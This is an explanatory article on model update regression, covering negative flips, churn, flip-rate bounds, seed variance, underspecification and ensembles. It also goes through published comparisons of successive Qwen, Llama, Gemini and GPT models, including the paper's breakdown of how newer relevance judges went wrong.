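# Why a more capable language model can fail simple cases that its predecessor handled

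## What it means for a newer model to lose a case

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers use such models to build assistants that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Developers replace these models often, and a new version usually scores higher than the old one on standard tests. It can still fail on questions that the old version answered correctly, including some that most people would find easy.

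Two models from Qwen, a family of freely downloadable models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, answered a multiple-choice question about which animal is the loudest on Earth. Qwen2.5-7B, released in September 2024, chose the blue whale, which matches the test's answer key. Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, present these answers as one of three illustrations they picked after the fact, so the example doesn't show how often such losses happen.

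When an answer key is wrong, an improvement can look like a loss. The key here is a little imprecise. Blue whales make the loudest sustained sound of any animal, according to the Marine Mammal Center's *What is the Loudest Animal on Earth?*, but Discover Wildlife's *What is the loudest animal in the world?* explains that a sperm whale's clicks are louder, though much shorter. The sperm whale would therefore have been a defensible answer. Qwen3-8B's answer, the howler monkey, would be defensible only if the question were about land animals, among which Garrod's *Why do howler monkeys scream?* ranks it as the loudest.

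Software engineers use the word *regression* when an update makes a program worse at something it used to do well, and researchers now use it for models too. A *negative flip* is a test item that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used the term for image classifiers. A *positive flip* is an old mistake that the new version corrects. If Qwen2.5-7B had also chosen the howler monkey, Qwen3-8B's error would not have been a regression. People who find a new model making a simple mistake often don't check the old model's answer, and without it they can't know whether the mistake is a regression or a weakness the old model also had.

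### How developers make a language model

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the *tokenizer*, splits the text into these tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The computation uses billions of adjustable numbers, the model's *weights*. The "7B" and "8B" in the Qwen names stand for roughly seven and eight billion weights.

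In the first and longest stage of training, the model works through an enormous collection of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. If it gave the true next token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The penalty is about 0.7 (in natural logarithms) when *p* = 0.5 and about 3.0 when *p* = 0.05. After trillions of these adjustments, the model is good at completing a sentence about the loudest animal on Earth with "the blue whale". This answer is a by-product of all the adjustments, not a fact that someone typed in, so it has no separate entry that a developer could copy into the next version.

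A model fresh from this stage continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore add *post-training*, which uses worked examples, human preferences or reinforcement learning (a method that makes high-scoring answers more probable). The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes training on more than a million worked examples, in areas including mathematics, code and reading tables, followed by two rounds of reinforcement learning. The developers prepared and checked the training data for the first round beforehand, while in the second a separate model scored answers for qualities such as truthfulness and conciseness.

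### What a new version changes

Qwen3-8B is a newly trained model, although some updates are only corrected editions of the previous model. It has 36 layers where Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so its weights cannot simply be the old weights with some repairs. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes new pre-training on about 36 trillion tokens, up from 18 trillion, in 119 languages and dialects, up from 29. The team added a normalisation step to the network's architecture to keep training stable. The team also changed post-training so that the larger models learn to reason at length before they answer, and smaller models in the family learn from the outputs of larger ones.

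Qwen2.5 models cleaned up text from scanned documents and wrote textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3 to train on, trillions of tokens in all. But they influenced Qwen3 only through this text, which was mixed with other training data, and nothing in this kind of training ensures that a new model will still give any particular answer the old one gave.

The tokenizer is an unlikely cause of the howler monkey failure. A new tokenizer can cut a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, but Qwen kept essentially the same one, with a vocabulary of about 151,600 tokens. The other changes were all made together, so a single lost case cannot show which of them mattered. Researchers who want to find causes therefore change one thing at a time. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) lists four things to vary: the training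 settings (including the random numbers used to start training), the size of the model, the amount of data, and the basic method the model uses to build its output.

Cai and colleagues also distinguish regression from *forgetting*, in which further training makes a model lose an ability it had before. Research on forgetting typically studies a model that learns new tasks after old ones. In an update, the task stays the same and the developers can still train on all the old data. The two overlap when a developer makes the new version by training the old one further. With Qwen3-8B, the user sees a regression, but it may not be forgetting, because the new weights may never have produced the right answer.

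One of the less visible changes is to the *training mix*, the kinds of data a model is trained on and the share of each. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, when the Qwen Team moved from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, it found that online shopping, social media and entertainment took up far too much of the text on the web, and that much of this text was repetitive or machine-written. The team sampled those subjects less and sampled science, technology and academic research more. A subject with a smaller share did not necessarily have less text, because the whole collection grew from 7 to 18 trillion tokens in the same update. For example, a subject whose share fell from 10% to 5% would still have grown from 0.7 to 0.9 trillion tokens, but it would supply a smaller part of the corrections that shape the weights.

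Whether a lost case hurts anyone depends on what users send. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives. It can grow without a model update, for instance when people start using new slang. It can also grow when developers move the training mix away from what some group of users types every day. A shop that runs its customer service on the model might notice this before the developers do.

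### The weights and the service around them

Users usually reach a model's weights through a service. The service puts standing instructions (the *system prompt*) before the user's question, may route the question to one of several models, sets how much the model reasons before answering, and runs on software that the operator updates from time to time. A *service change* alters any of these without changing the weights, and to users it can look just like a new model.

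Qwen3 illustrates the difference clearly because the same weights can run in two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, up to a budget the user can set. In the other mode, it answers immediately. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* records that performance rises as the budget grows. Sheng and Lu turned thinking off and took the model's most probable option as its answer, so the howler monkey is Qwen3-8B's answer under those settings. With thinking on, the same weights might have chosen the whale. A company that turned thinking off to save money could therefore see the model fail cases it used to handle, even though its weights hadn't changed.

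### Counting what an update loses

Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 prompts through both versions and marks each answer right or wrong. The numbers here are invented.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| **Old version wrong** | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

*Aggregate accuracy*, the share of all items answered correctly, rises from 80% to 85%. A release announcement would truthfully report those two figures, but they don't show that the gain of 50 prompts is the difference between 170 positive flips and 120 negative flips. *Churn*, the share of items whose result changes in either direction, is 29%.

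There are two ways to turn the 120 into a rate:

- The *negative flip rate* divides by all test items: 120 / 1,000 = 12%.
- The *conditional negative flip rate* divides by the items the old version answered correctly: 120 / 800 = 15%.

The first rate is useful for tracking accuracy, because the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate gives the change in accuracy (17% − 12% = 5 percentage points). The conditional rate is more useful to a customer with a working product, because it measures how much of what used to work has stopped working. For the same number of negative flips, the gap between the two rates is wider when the old version was less accurate. If the old version had been right on only 400 prompts, 120 flips would still be 12% of the test but 30% of everything that had worked. Published negative flip rates may not be comparable, because Yan and colleagues divide by all items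 while Sheng and Lu use the same name for the conditional rate.

The right-hand column separates old errors from new ones. The new version makes 150 mistakes. Its predecessor also made 30 of them, so the other 120, or 80%, are new. Cai and colleagues call this percentage the *negative flip impact*.

The two averages don't determine any of this. An update from 80% to 85% on 1,000 prompts could involve no negative flips, if the new version keeps all 800 old successes and adds 50, or as many as 150, if all its mistakes are on prompts that the old version got right. The invented table has 120, near the top of that range, because its new version fails 15% of prompts whether the old one got them right or wrong, as if the old result had no bearing on which prompts are hard. With real models, some prompts are usually hard for both versions, which leaves room for fewer flips at the same averages.

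### Where losses can hide

Averages also hide *uneven capability gains*, which are improvements that vary by task. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives an example from models with 32 billion weights, tested before post-training. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5 scored 83.3 and Qwen3 scored 83.6. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam of the same type and the source of the whale question, the score rose from 55.1 to 65.5. When gains differ this much between two similar exams, there is no reason to expect a gain on every narrower group of questions, and scores on some may fall.

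Such a group is called a *slice*, a subset of test items that share a feature such as subject, language or format. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 prompts contain dates in an unusual format, and the old version handled 36 of them while the new one handles 26. Accuracy on the slice drops from 90% to 65%. This lowers the overall score by one percentage point, which gains on other prompts easily offset.

The dates are an example of an *edge case*, an input that is rare or unusual in training or use. An edge case may be easy for a person, since even a child can read a date in an odd format. A standard calculus problem is hard for most adults but isn't an edge case, because such problems are common in training text. Edge cases barely affect an average score because there are so few of them. If a type of input makes up one prompt in a thousand, a model can go from always getting it right to always getting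 it wrong, and the score will drop by only a tenth of a percentage point. A newer model can also lose common cases, as when Qwen3-8B missed a stock trivia question about the loudest animal.

The 120 lost prompts have several possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same update. Some losses may be due to chance and selection, because a list of questions the old version got right includes some it got right by luck. Changes in training may have weakened an ability the old version had, or the new version may never have learned it. The new version may also be more likely to answer the usual form of a familiar-looking question when the prompt contains an unusual one. Or a change to the service may have altered the answers while the weights stayed the same.

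## Why a higher average does not preserve every correct answer

The accuracies of two versions limit how many correct answers an update can lose, but the limits are wide. Write *a* for the old version's accuracy, *b* for the new version's and *n* for the negative flip rate. Every test item then falls into one of four groups:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | *a* − *n* | *n* |
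| **Old version wrong** | *b* − *a* + *n* | 1 − *b* − *n* |

No group can hold fewer than zero items. The negative flip rate therefore cannot exceed *a* or 1 − *b*, and it cannot be lower than *a* − *b* or zero:

max(0, *a* − *b*) ≤ *n* ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *b*)

For an update from 80% to 85%, this gives a range of 0 to 15%, the same as in the invented example of 1,000 prompts. When an update raises accuracy, the lower limit is zero, so the update need not lose any correct answers. But the upper limit stays above zero until the new version is perfect, so a higher average alone cannot rule out losses.

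If the two versions' errors were independent, the negative flip rate would be *a*(1 − *b*), which is the 12% in that example. The rate is lower when the same prompts are hard for both versions. Suppose 750 of the prompts are easy and 250 are hard. The old version answers 96% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones correctly, and the new version answers 98% and 46%. The overall accuracies are still 80% and 85%. Even if errors are independent within each group, the easy prompts produce about 14 negative flips and the hard ones about 43. The total is about 58 instead of 120, and three-quarters of these flips are on the hard prompts, which the old version usually got wrong.

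Yan and colleagues measured this overlap in image classifiers. They trained the same network, a ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each copy misclassified about 30% of the test images. If the errors had been independent, 21% of the images would have been negative flips, but only 6.4% were. Yan and colleagues attributed the overlap to the copies' shared training data.

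### Training the same model twice

The two copies of ResNet-18 differed only by chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the *random seed* fixes these choices. Early research on negative flips mainly studied replacing an old model with a better one, but it also showed that changing the seed alone is enough to cause them. When Yan and colleagues compared two copies of a larger network, ResNet-152, both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one copy with the other would turn about 5.2% of the images into negative flips without raising accuracy.

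Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in language tasks. They adapted BERT, a small language model with 110 million weights, to each task several times with different seeds. When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, average accuracy stayed at 86.03% while 4.2% of the items were negative flips. On three other tasks, the rate was between 2.3% and 3.6%. Cai and colleagues later observed a rate of at least 1.55% in sentence parsing.

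These rates are a baseline for judging real upgrades. When Xie and colleagues replaced BERT with a version three times its size, negative flip rates on the same four tasks were between 2.8% and 5.9%, not much higher than for a new seed. Many of these flips might therefore have occurred even if they had only retrained the old model. On one task, which asks whether two Quora questions are equivalent, the upgrade raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but caused negative flips on 2.8% of items, eight times the gain.

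An update normally changes the training data too. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained chemistry classifiers on random resamplings of the same data. Across nine benchmarks, two retrained classifiers differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. These were small networks with at most 4,658 training examples, so the size of the effect may be different in large language models.

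### Many models fit the same data

Equally accurate copies can disagree because the training data do not settle how a model should treat every input. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on test data resembling the training data. Similarly, the pairs (3, 7) and (9, 1) both satisfy the equation *x* + *y* = 10 but give different values for *x*. Checking the sum cannot distinguish the pairs, just as an ordinary test may not reveal that two models would treat a rare input differently.

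D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of another image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of a set showing objects in less common settings and arrangements.

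Misleading training data cause a different kind of failure. In some medical image collections, doctors had drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a classifier could learn to look for the ink. Every model trained on such pictures might make this mistake, in which case an update would not introduce it. Underspecification can introduce a new mistake, because the old version may have learned a sound rule by luck and the new version a poor one that works equally well on ordinary tests.

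Models with nearly the same average score can differ widely on sentences that people find easy. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs in which the subject and object change places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did relatively well on this type of sentence used syntax, while those that failed relied on something close to counting shared words. If a developer replaced one of the better copies with one of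 the worst, the standard score could rise by a point even though the new version failed every swapped pair.

Xie and colleagues saw similar all-or-nothing results when they generated 500 test cases for each of several language skills. Their original BERT made no errors on sentence pairs that differed only by a synonym. The larger BERT failed 77% of them on average across five seeds. In general, a copy passed nearly all the cases in a test or failed nearly all of them. A new model can therefore start failing many inputs that need the same rule, even when the overall negative flip rate is small.

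Larger models trained on more data may have less of this problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested an image classifier that was first trained on a much larger dataset. Its copies disagreed less often, but still on 6% of the ordinary photographs and 25% of the unusual ones. Fully training a current large language model a hundred times would be very expensive, so the direct evidence comes from much smaller models.

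### Why averaging several models reduces flips

An *ensemble* averages the outputs of several models to produce one answer. When Yan and colleagues replaced each ResNet-18 with an ensemble of 16, the negative flip rate fell from 6.4% to 1.7%, even though the two ensembles shared no members.

One can treat a model's score for each possible answer as the sum of a part that all copies share and a part that depends on the seed. Averaging does not change the shared part, but if the seed-dependent parts are independent, averaging 16 of them reduces their typical size to a quarter. Two ensembles therefore give more similar scores than two single models do, and fewer answers change between them. In a related explanation, Xie and colleagues propose that each copy relies on only some of the useful patterns in the data, while an ensemble combines the patterns its copies use.

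The ResNet-18 figures suggest that ensembles reduce negative flips mostly by increasing the overlap between the old and new models' errors. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) instead attributes most of the reduction to ensembles' higher accuracy. The ResNet-18 error rate fell from about 30% to 26%, which would have lowered the negative flip rate only to about 5.9% if the errors had overlapped as much as before. Greater overlap accounts for the rest of the drop, from 5.9% to 1.7%. Yan and colleagues also found that flips kept decreasing as they added models, even after accuracy had levelled off.

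A single model can also reduce negative flips if it is typical of its kind. Xie and colleagues trained 20 copies of BERT and picked the one with the fewest negative flips relative to the other 19. When it replaced older copies, its negative flip rate averaged 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for an ordinary copy and 3.1% for ensembles of five. The test had only about 200 items, so the difference between 2.8% and 3.1% means little.

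Ensembles are rarely a practical remedy. Running 16 models costs about 16 times as much as running one, and the old version has to be an ensemble too, so the method doesn't help a developer who has already released a single model. Ensembles also work less well when the versions differ in more than their random seed. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, they cut the negative flip rate by an average of 56% when the new version was another BERT of the same size, but by only 21% when it was the larger BERT. Prastalo and Jablonka found that ensembles whose members shared training data did not reliably reduce the disagreement caused by resampling that data. Giving each of five members its own resample reduced that disagreement by 40% to 54%. Averaging removes only the kinds of difference that exist among the members, so an ensemble whose members differ only in seed would probably do little to offset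 a change in the training mix.

### Losses that appear when nothing got worse

A language model usually chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer a prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. If two versions each answer a prompt correctly 90% of the time and someone tries it once on each, the chance that the old version succeeds and the new one fails is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Over 1,000 such prompts, two equally capable versions would produce about 90 apparent negative flips, along with about 90 apparent positive flips. If the new version's success rate had really dropped to 60%, the chance of the same result on one prompt would be 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. Distinguishing a real drop from chance therefore requires running the prompt repeatedly on each version.

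A user who retests only the prompts that the old version answered correctly can see losses but not gains, which can make the new version look worse than it is. For example, the old version might always answer 500 of 1,000 prompts correctly and answer each of the other 500 correctly 60% of the time. In one run it passes 800, and a user saves those 800 as a checklist. The new version also answers the first 500 perfectly and improves to 70% on the rest, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 85% and it is no worse on any prompt. On average, however, it fails 90 of the 800 prompts on the checklist. It also passes 140 of the 200 prompts that the old version failed, but the user does not retest those.

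The old version would have done even worse on its own checklist, failing 120 of the 800 in a second run. This effect is called *regression toward the mean*. When people select items for good results that were partly due to luck, the results tend to be less good the next time. The term is unrelated to software regression, although people can easily mistake the effect for one.

A developer who picks the candidate model with the best benchmark score may be picking a better model or just one that scored well by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) adapted BERT to a sentence-pair task 1,000 times with different seeds. The 15% of runs that did best on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 percentage points on another set. With the larger BERT, good results carried over more because the runs really did differ in quality.

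Making a model always choose its most probable token removes the randomness in answering, but some of the old version's successes will still be due to luck in training. Each ResNet-18 classifier always gave the same answer for the same image, yet one copy missed about 9% of the images that the other, equally accurate copy classified correctly.

### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

If newer models increasingly fail on the same questions, updates between them should produce fewer flips for a given pair of accuracies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure of similarity called *error consistency*, which can be converted directly into flips. Two models with independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on a share *c* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of the items. If *s* is the share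 on which they actually match in this way, error consistency is

*k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 when the models succeed and fail on exactly the same items. Churn equals 1 − *s*, which is (1 − *k*)(1 − *c*), and the negative flip rate is half of what remains after subtracting the gain in accuracy from churn. For an update from 80% to 85%:

| Error consistency | Churn | Negative flip rate |
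|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 7.3% | 1.1% |

By this measure, the two copies of ResNet-18 had an error consistency of about 0.7.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for chance agreement. But their similarity measure also depends on which wrong answer a model prefers and how much probability it assigns to each option. Two models could become more similar by this measure because they choose the same wrong answer more often. That would not prevent any negative flips, which are questions the older model answered correctly and the newer one gets wrong.

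Even models with strikingly similar errors can differ on which questions they answer correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate pairs agreed more often. An update from one model to another cannot lose a correct answer on a question that both miss, so the paper's results for questions that at least one model missed are more relevant here. On those questions, typical pairs from different developers gave the same answer only about 24% of the time. Dividing 24% by 60% suggests, very roughly, that both models missed 40% of these questions and only one missed the other 60%, partly because some pairs combined a strong model with a weak one.

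Successive versions from one developer probably overlap more than this. Kim and colleagues found higher agreement between models that shared a developer or a basic design. When two related Llama models from Meta both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer, so their trend applies to models from different developers, not to successive versions of one model.

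If the trend also holds for updates, users should see fewer negative flips, but the remaining errors may be just as likely to be new. With an error consistency of 0.5, an update from 95% to 96% accuracy would have a negative flip rate of about 1.7%, but those flips would make up about 41% of the new version's errors. The share is 32% for the update from 80% to 85%, partly because that update's gain in accuracy is larger.

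### Which answers an update loses

Flips also occur within a single training run, when a model gets a training example right and later gets it wrong. Each training step follows the average correction for a batch of examples, which can be the wrong correction for some of them. Adam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images of house numbers by adjusting each step to avoid making the model's prediction worse for any image. This removed many flips, but not all of them.

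A model can start answering a question wrong even while training makes the right answer more probable. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.40 to 0.45, which reduces the penalty from 0.92 to 0.80. If the probability of one wrong answer rises from 0.35 to 0.50 at the same time, the model switches to preferring the wrong answer. The penalty still falls because it depends only on the probability of the right answer.

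Close calls like this one are the most likely to flip, and Adam and colleagues cite earlier work in which the items that flipped most during training also tended to flip between versions. But these tendencies do not identify in advance which items will be lost. Yan and colleagues estimated how uncertain their classifiers were about each image and found that negative flips had relatively high uncertainty, but so did many images that did not flip. The bounds do not identify the lost items either, because they give only the number. The theory also does not explain why losses cluster by subject. Underspecification can account for a group of sentences that fail together because they all depend on word order, but questions about law or chemistry draw on many separate facts and skills.

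## Comparisons of released versions on the same questions

Most counts of negative flips in released models use one answer per question, so they mix real losses with luck. To reduce this problem, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, with 500 each on physics, law, psychology and economics. The paper compared Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B (thinking turned off), the two models that disagreed on MMLU-Pro's whale question. It also compared Meta's Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller update. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7% for Qwen and from 37.0% to 38.6% for Llama.

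To decide which questions had really changed, Cacioli borrowed the *Reliable Change Index* (RCI) from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. For each question:

RCI = (*p*_new − *p*_old) / *S*

Here *p*_old and *p*_new are the shares of each version's ten answers that were correct, and *S* estimates how much their difference would vary by chance. A question counts as reliably improved if the index is above 1.96 and as reliably deteriorated if it is below −1.96. If *S* is right, chance alone produces a value outside those limits about 5% of the time.

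Cacioli estimated *S* from how closely the two halves of each version's answers agreed. Each version's measurement error is SD × √(1 − *r*), where SD is the spread of scores across questions and *r* is the agreement between halves, adjusted because each half is shorter than the full set. *S* is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. For Llama, the errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so *S* is 0.085.

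If Llama 3 answers a question correctly seven times out of ten and Llama 3.1 does so five times, the index is (0.5 − 0.7) / 0.085 = −2.35, and the question counts as reliably deteriorated. For both pairs of models, a change of two answers out of ten is enough to count as reliable.

By this standard, 306 questions (15.3%) improved and 254 (12.7%) deteriorated when Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5. These gains and losses mostly cancel out, leaving an overall improvement of 2.8 percentage points. Two-thirds of the questions could not show a change in either direction because both versions always got them right or both always got them wrong. Of the other 652 questions, 39% deteriorated.

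### How much of the change was chance

The index overstates change on questions that a model gets right only some of the time. If a version has a 50% chance of answering correctly, its score over ten answers has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.158. The difference between two such versions has a standard error of 0.224, more than two and a half times the value of *S* for Llama. *S* is too small for these questions because it is an average over the whole test, including the many questions on which the answers never vary.

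In the worked example, the binomial standard error is 0.214. Dividing the change by this instead of *S* gives −0.93, which is well within the range of chance. Two identical versions that each had a 50% chance of success would differ by at least two answers about half the time, so the index would label about half of such questions as reliably changed. Cacioli acknowledges that using one error term for every question is a simplification, but reports finding even more change with separate terms for easy and hard questions. That finding doesn't resolve the problem, because independent answers to a 50–50 question vary as much as the binomial formula predicts.

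Many of the changes were nevertheless too large to be due to chance. Among Qwen's 560 changed questions, the median change was nine answers out of ten, and about 472 questions changed by at least four. Even if all 652 questions had been 50–50 for both versions, chance would have produced only about 75 changes of that size. Only about 88 of the changed questions moved by fewer than four answers, so at least 166 of the 254 losses must have been of four or more. Chance could explain at most about 38 of those large losses. Qwen3 was therefore much less likely than Qwen2.5 to correctly answer some questions that Qwen2.5 usually got right. However, Cacioli had no retrained copy of Qwen2.5, so the experiment cannot show whether Qwen3 lost more than a copy trained with a new random seed would have.

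The Llama results are less clear because the paper reports 426 reliably changed questions in one place but 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591, in another. The published rates for the whole test, 11.0% improved and 10.3% deteriorated, match the smaller count. The larger count would give 16.1% and 13.5%. The larger count seems to fit the stated formula better, since a change of two answers is enough under that formula, while the smaller count may have required three. Either count supports the paper's general finding of many changes in both directions.

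Cacioli also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the version labels to estimate what results to expect if the labels made no difference. The published cutoffs suggest that each shuffle swapped the old and new scores on randomly chosen questions. A swap turns a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain, so the number of changed questions stays the same. With 560 changed questions, a typical shuffle would have about 280 gains, and 95% of shuffles would have no more than about 299, which matches the paper's cutoff of 299 for Qwen.

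The test therefore addresses the direction of the changes, not whether they exist. Qwen's 306 gains exceed the cutoff, which is evidence that gains outnumbered losses by more than chance. Its 254 losses do not exceed it, but that is not evidence that they are noise. For Llama, the paper reports that both gains and losses exceeded a cutoff of 229. This is impossible if the counts are consistent, because gains and losses cannot both make up more than half of the changed questions. A cutoff of 229 fits 426 changed questions, but Cacioli compared it with gains and losses that add up to 591. The cutoff for 591 changed questions would be about 315, and Llama's gains would exceed it but its losses would not, as with Qwen.

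### Losses by subject

The two updates had net losses in different subjects. Llama 3.1 had more gains than losses in economics, law and psychology, but in physics only 66 questions improved for every 100 that deteriorated. Qwen3 had more gains than losses in economics, physics and psychology, but in law only 80 questions improved for every 100 that deteriorated. The questions that changed were also largely different. Across 431 questions that could show a change in both families, the correlation between the two families' index values was only 0.11.

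Regression toward the mean explains some of the losses on questions that the old version had nearly always answered correctly, since those scores had little room to rise. Cacioli points out that it does not explain why one model family got worse at physics and the other at law. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence accounts for only some negative flips, which also suggests that the losses are not limited to questions the old model narrowly got right.

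A statistical test confirmed that the balance of gains and losses differed between subjects, but it didn't test each subject separately. If a quarter of Qwen's changed questions were in law, the ratio would mean about 62 gains and 78 losses. A split at least that uneven would occur about 20% of the time even if gains and losses were equally likely. Under the same assumptions, Llama's physics result would be about 59 gains and 89 losses, which would occur about 2% of the time. The evidence that Llama 3.1 got worse at physics is therefore stronger than the evidence that Qwen3 got worse at law. Both results come from multiple-choice exams, so they are weak evidence of how well either model would help a physicist or a lawyer.

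### What a single answer misses

Cacioli also tested the Llama models the usual way, taking one answer per question and always choosing the most probable token. This test flagged 329 questions as changed, but the index classified 83 of them (25%) as not reliably changed. The test also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that the index classified as changed. A single answer can miss a partial loss because a correct answer whose chance falls from 100% to 60% may still be the most probable one. Users whose service samples answers at random would still start seeing failures.

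Of the questions that single answers flagged, 25% were unchanged according to the index. The paper's summary misreports this as the share of unchanged questions that were falsely flagged, which was only about 5%. The 42% may also be too high, since the index counts some noise as change. Earlier studies of negative flips, including the one that introduced the MUSCLE training method, relied on single answers.

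### Judging search results with fixed instructions

Some researchers use language models instead of people to judge whether search results are relevant. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested whether a newer model can replace an older one in this job with the same instructions. Each test item was a search query and a passage that human assessors had graded from 0 to 3 for relevance. A model's judgement counted as correct only if it matched the human grade exactly.

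The researchers used two existing sets of instructions. UMBRELA instructs the model to consider the query and passage step by step and give a grade. EXAM has the model rate how well the passage answers each of several questions about the query, then converts the ratings into a grade. The questions stayed the same for all versions in a model family, so a new version could not change its results by writing different questions.

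The table shows results for five updates with UMBRELA. The two accuracy changes are for the 2019 and 2020 test collections, while the negative flip rates combine both. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures and gives a range because the old version's accuracy differed between collections.

| Update | Change in accuracy, 2019 / 2020 (points) | Negative flip rate | Conditional negative flip rate |
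|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | −20.2 / −21.6 | 28.0% | 46–50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | −15.4 / −10.7 | 22.6% | 38–39% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | +13.0 / +16.9 | 6.7% | 28–29% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | +7.3 / +3.1 | 5.7% | 10–12% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | +1.6 / −0.4 | 2.3% | 4–5% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as the share of GPT-4o mini's correct judgements that GPT-5 mini got wrong, but this contradicts their accuracy figures. Accuracy on the 2019 collection fell from 55.8% to 35.6%, so GPT-5 mini must have misjudged at least 36% of the items that GPT-4o mini got right. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all items, which means GPT-5 mini misjudged nearly half of those that GPT-4o mini got right.

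The Llama figures confirm this reading. The loss rate was 6.7% when Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, and 21.8% when Llama 3 replaced Llama 3.1. The difference of 15.1 points lies between the accuracy gains on the two collections, as expected if both rates are shares of all items. Llama 3.1 misjudged more than a quarter of the items that Llama 3 had judged correctly, even though accuracy rose by at least 13 points on each collection.

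GPT-5 mini was considerably better at recognising relevant passages than the 28.0% might suggest. On the 2020 collection, its grades correlated with the human grades at 0.544, compared with 0.550 for GPT-4o mini. On the 2019 collection, the correlation fell from 0.609 to 0.557. The newer model therefore ranked passages almost as well but often gave them different grades. This would matter to a researcher who uses the grades directly, but adjusting the instructions or the grade cutoffs might fix much of it.

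With the EXAM instructions, the same update raised accuracy by 6.1 points on the 2019 collection and 1.0 point on the 2020 collection, with a negative flip rate of 11.5%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the list of questions guided the newer model. They found that in smaller updates, EXAM usually caused more flips than UMBRELA. For example, when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 2.5 Flash, the negative flip rate was 4.8% with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM. They suggest that a task with more steps gives a small change in the model more chances to alter the final grade.

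The low rate of 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash may include some noise. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini tests three times on the 2019 collection, and accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. But without a count of the individual judgements that changed when the same version ran twice, it is unclear how much of the 2.3% is due to the update.

### How the newer judges went wrong

Yu and colleagues also examined the written reasoning behind judgements that older Gemini Flash versions got right and newer ones got wrong. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the query, the passage, the human grade and both versions' reasoning, and asked it to identify where the newer version had gone wrong. The analysis covered 4,933 such losses with UMBRELA and 6,854 with EXAM, counted across many pairs of versions.

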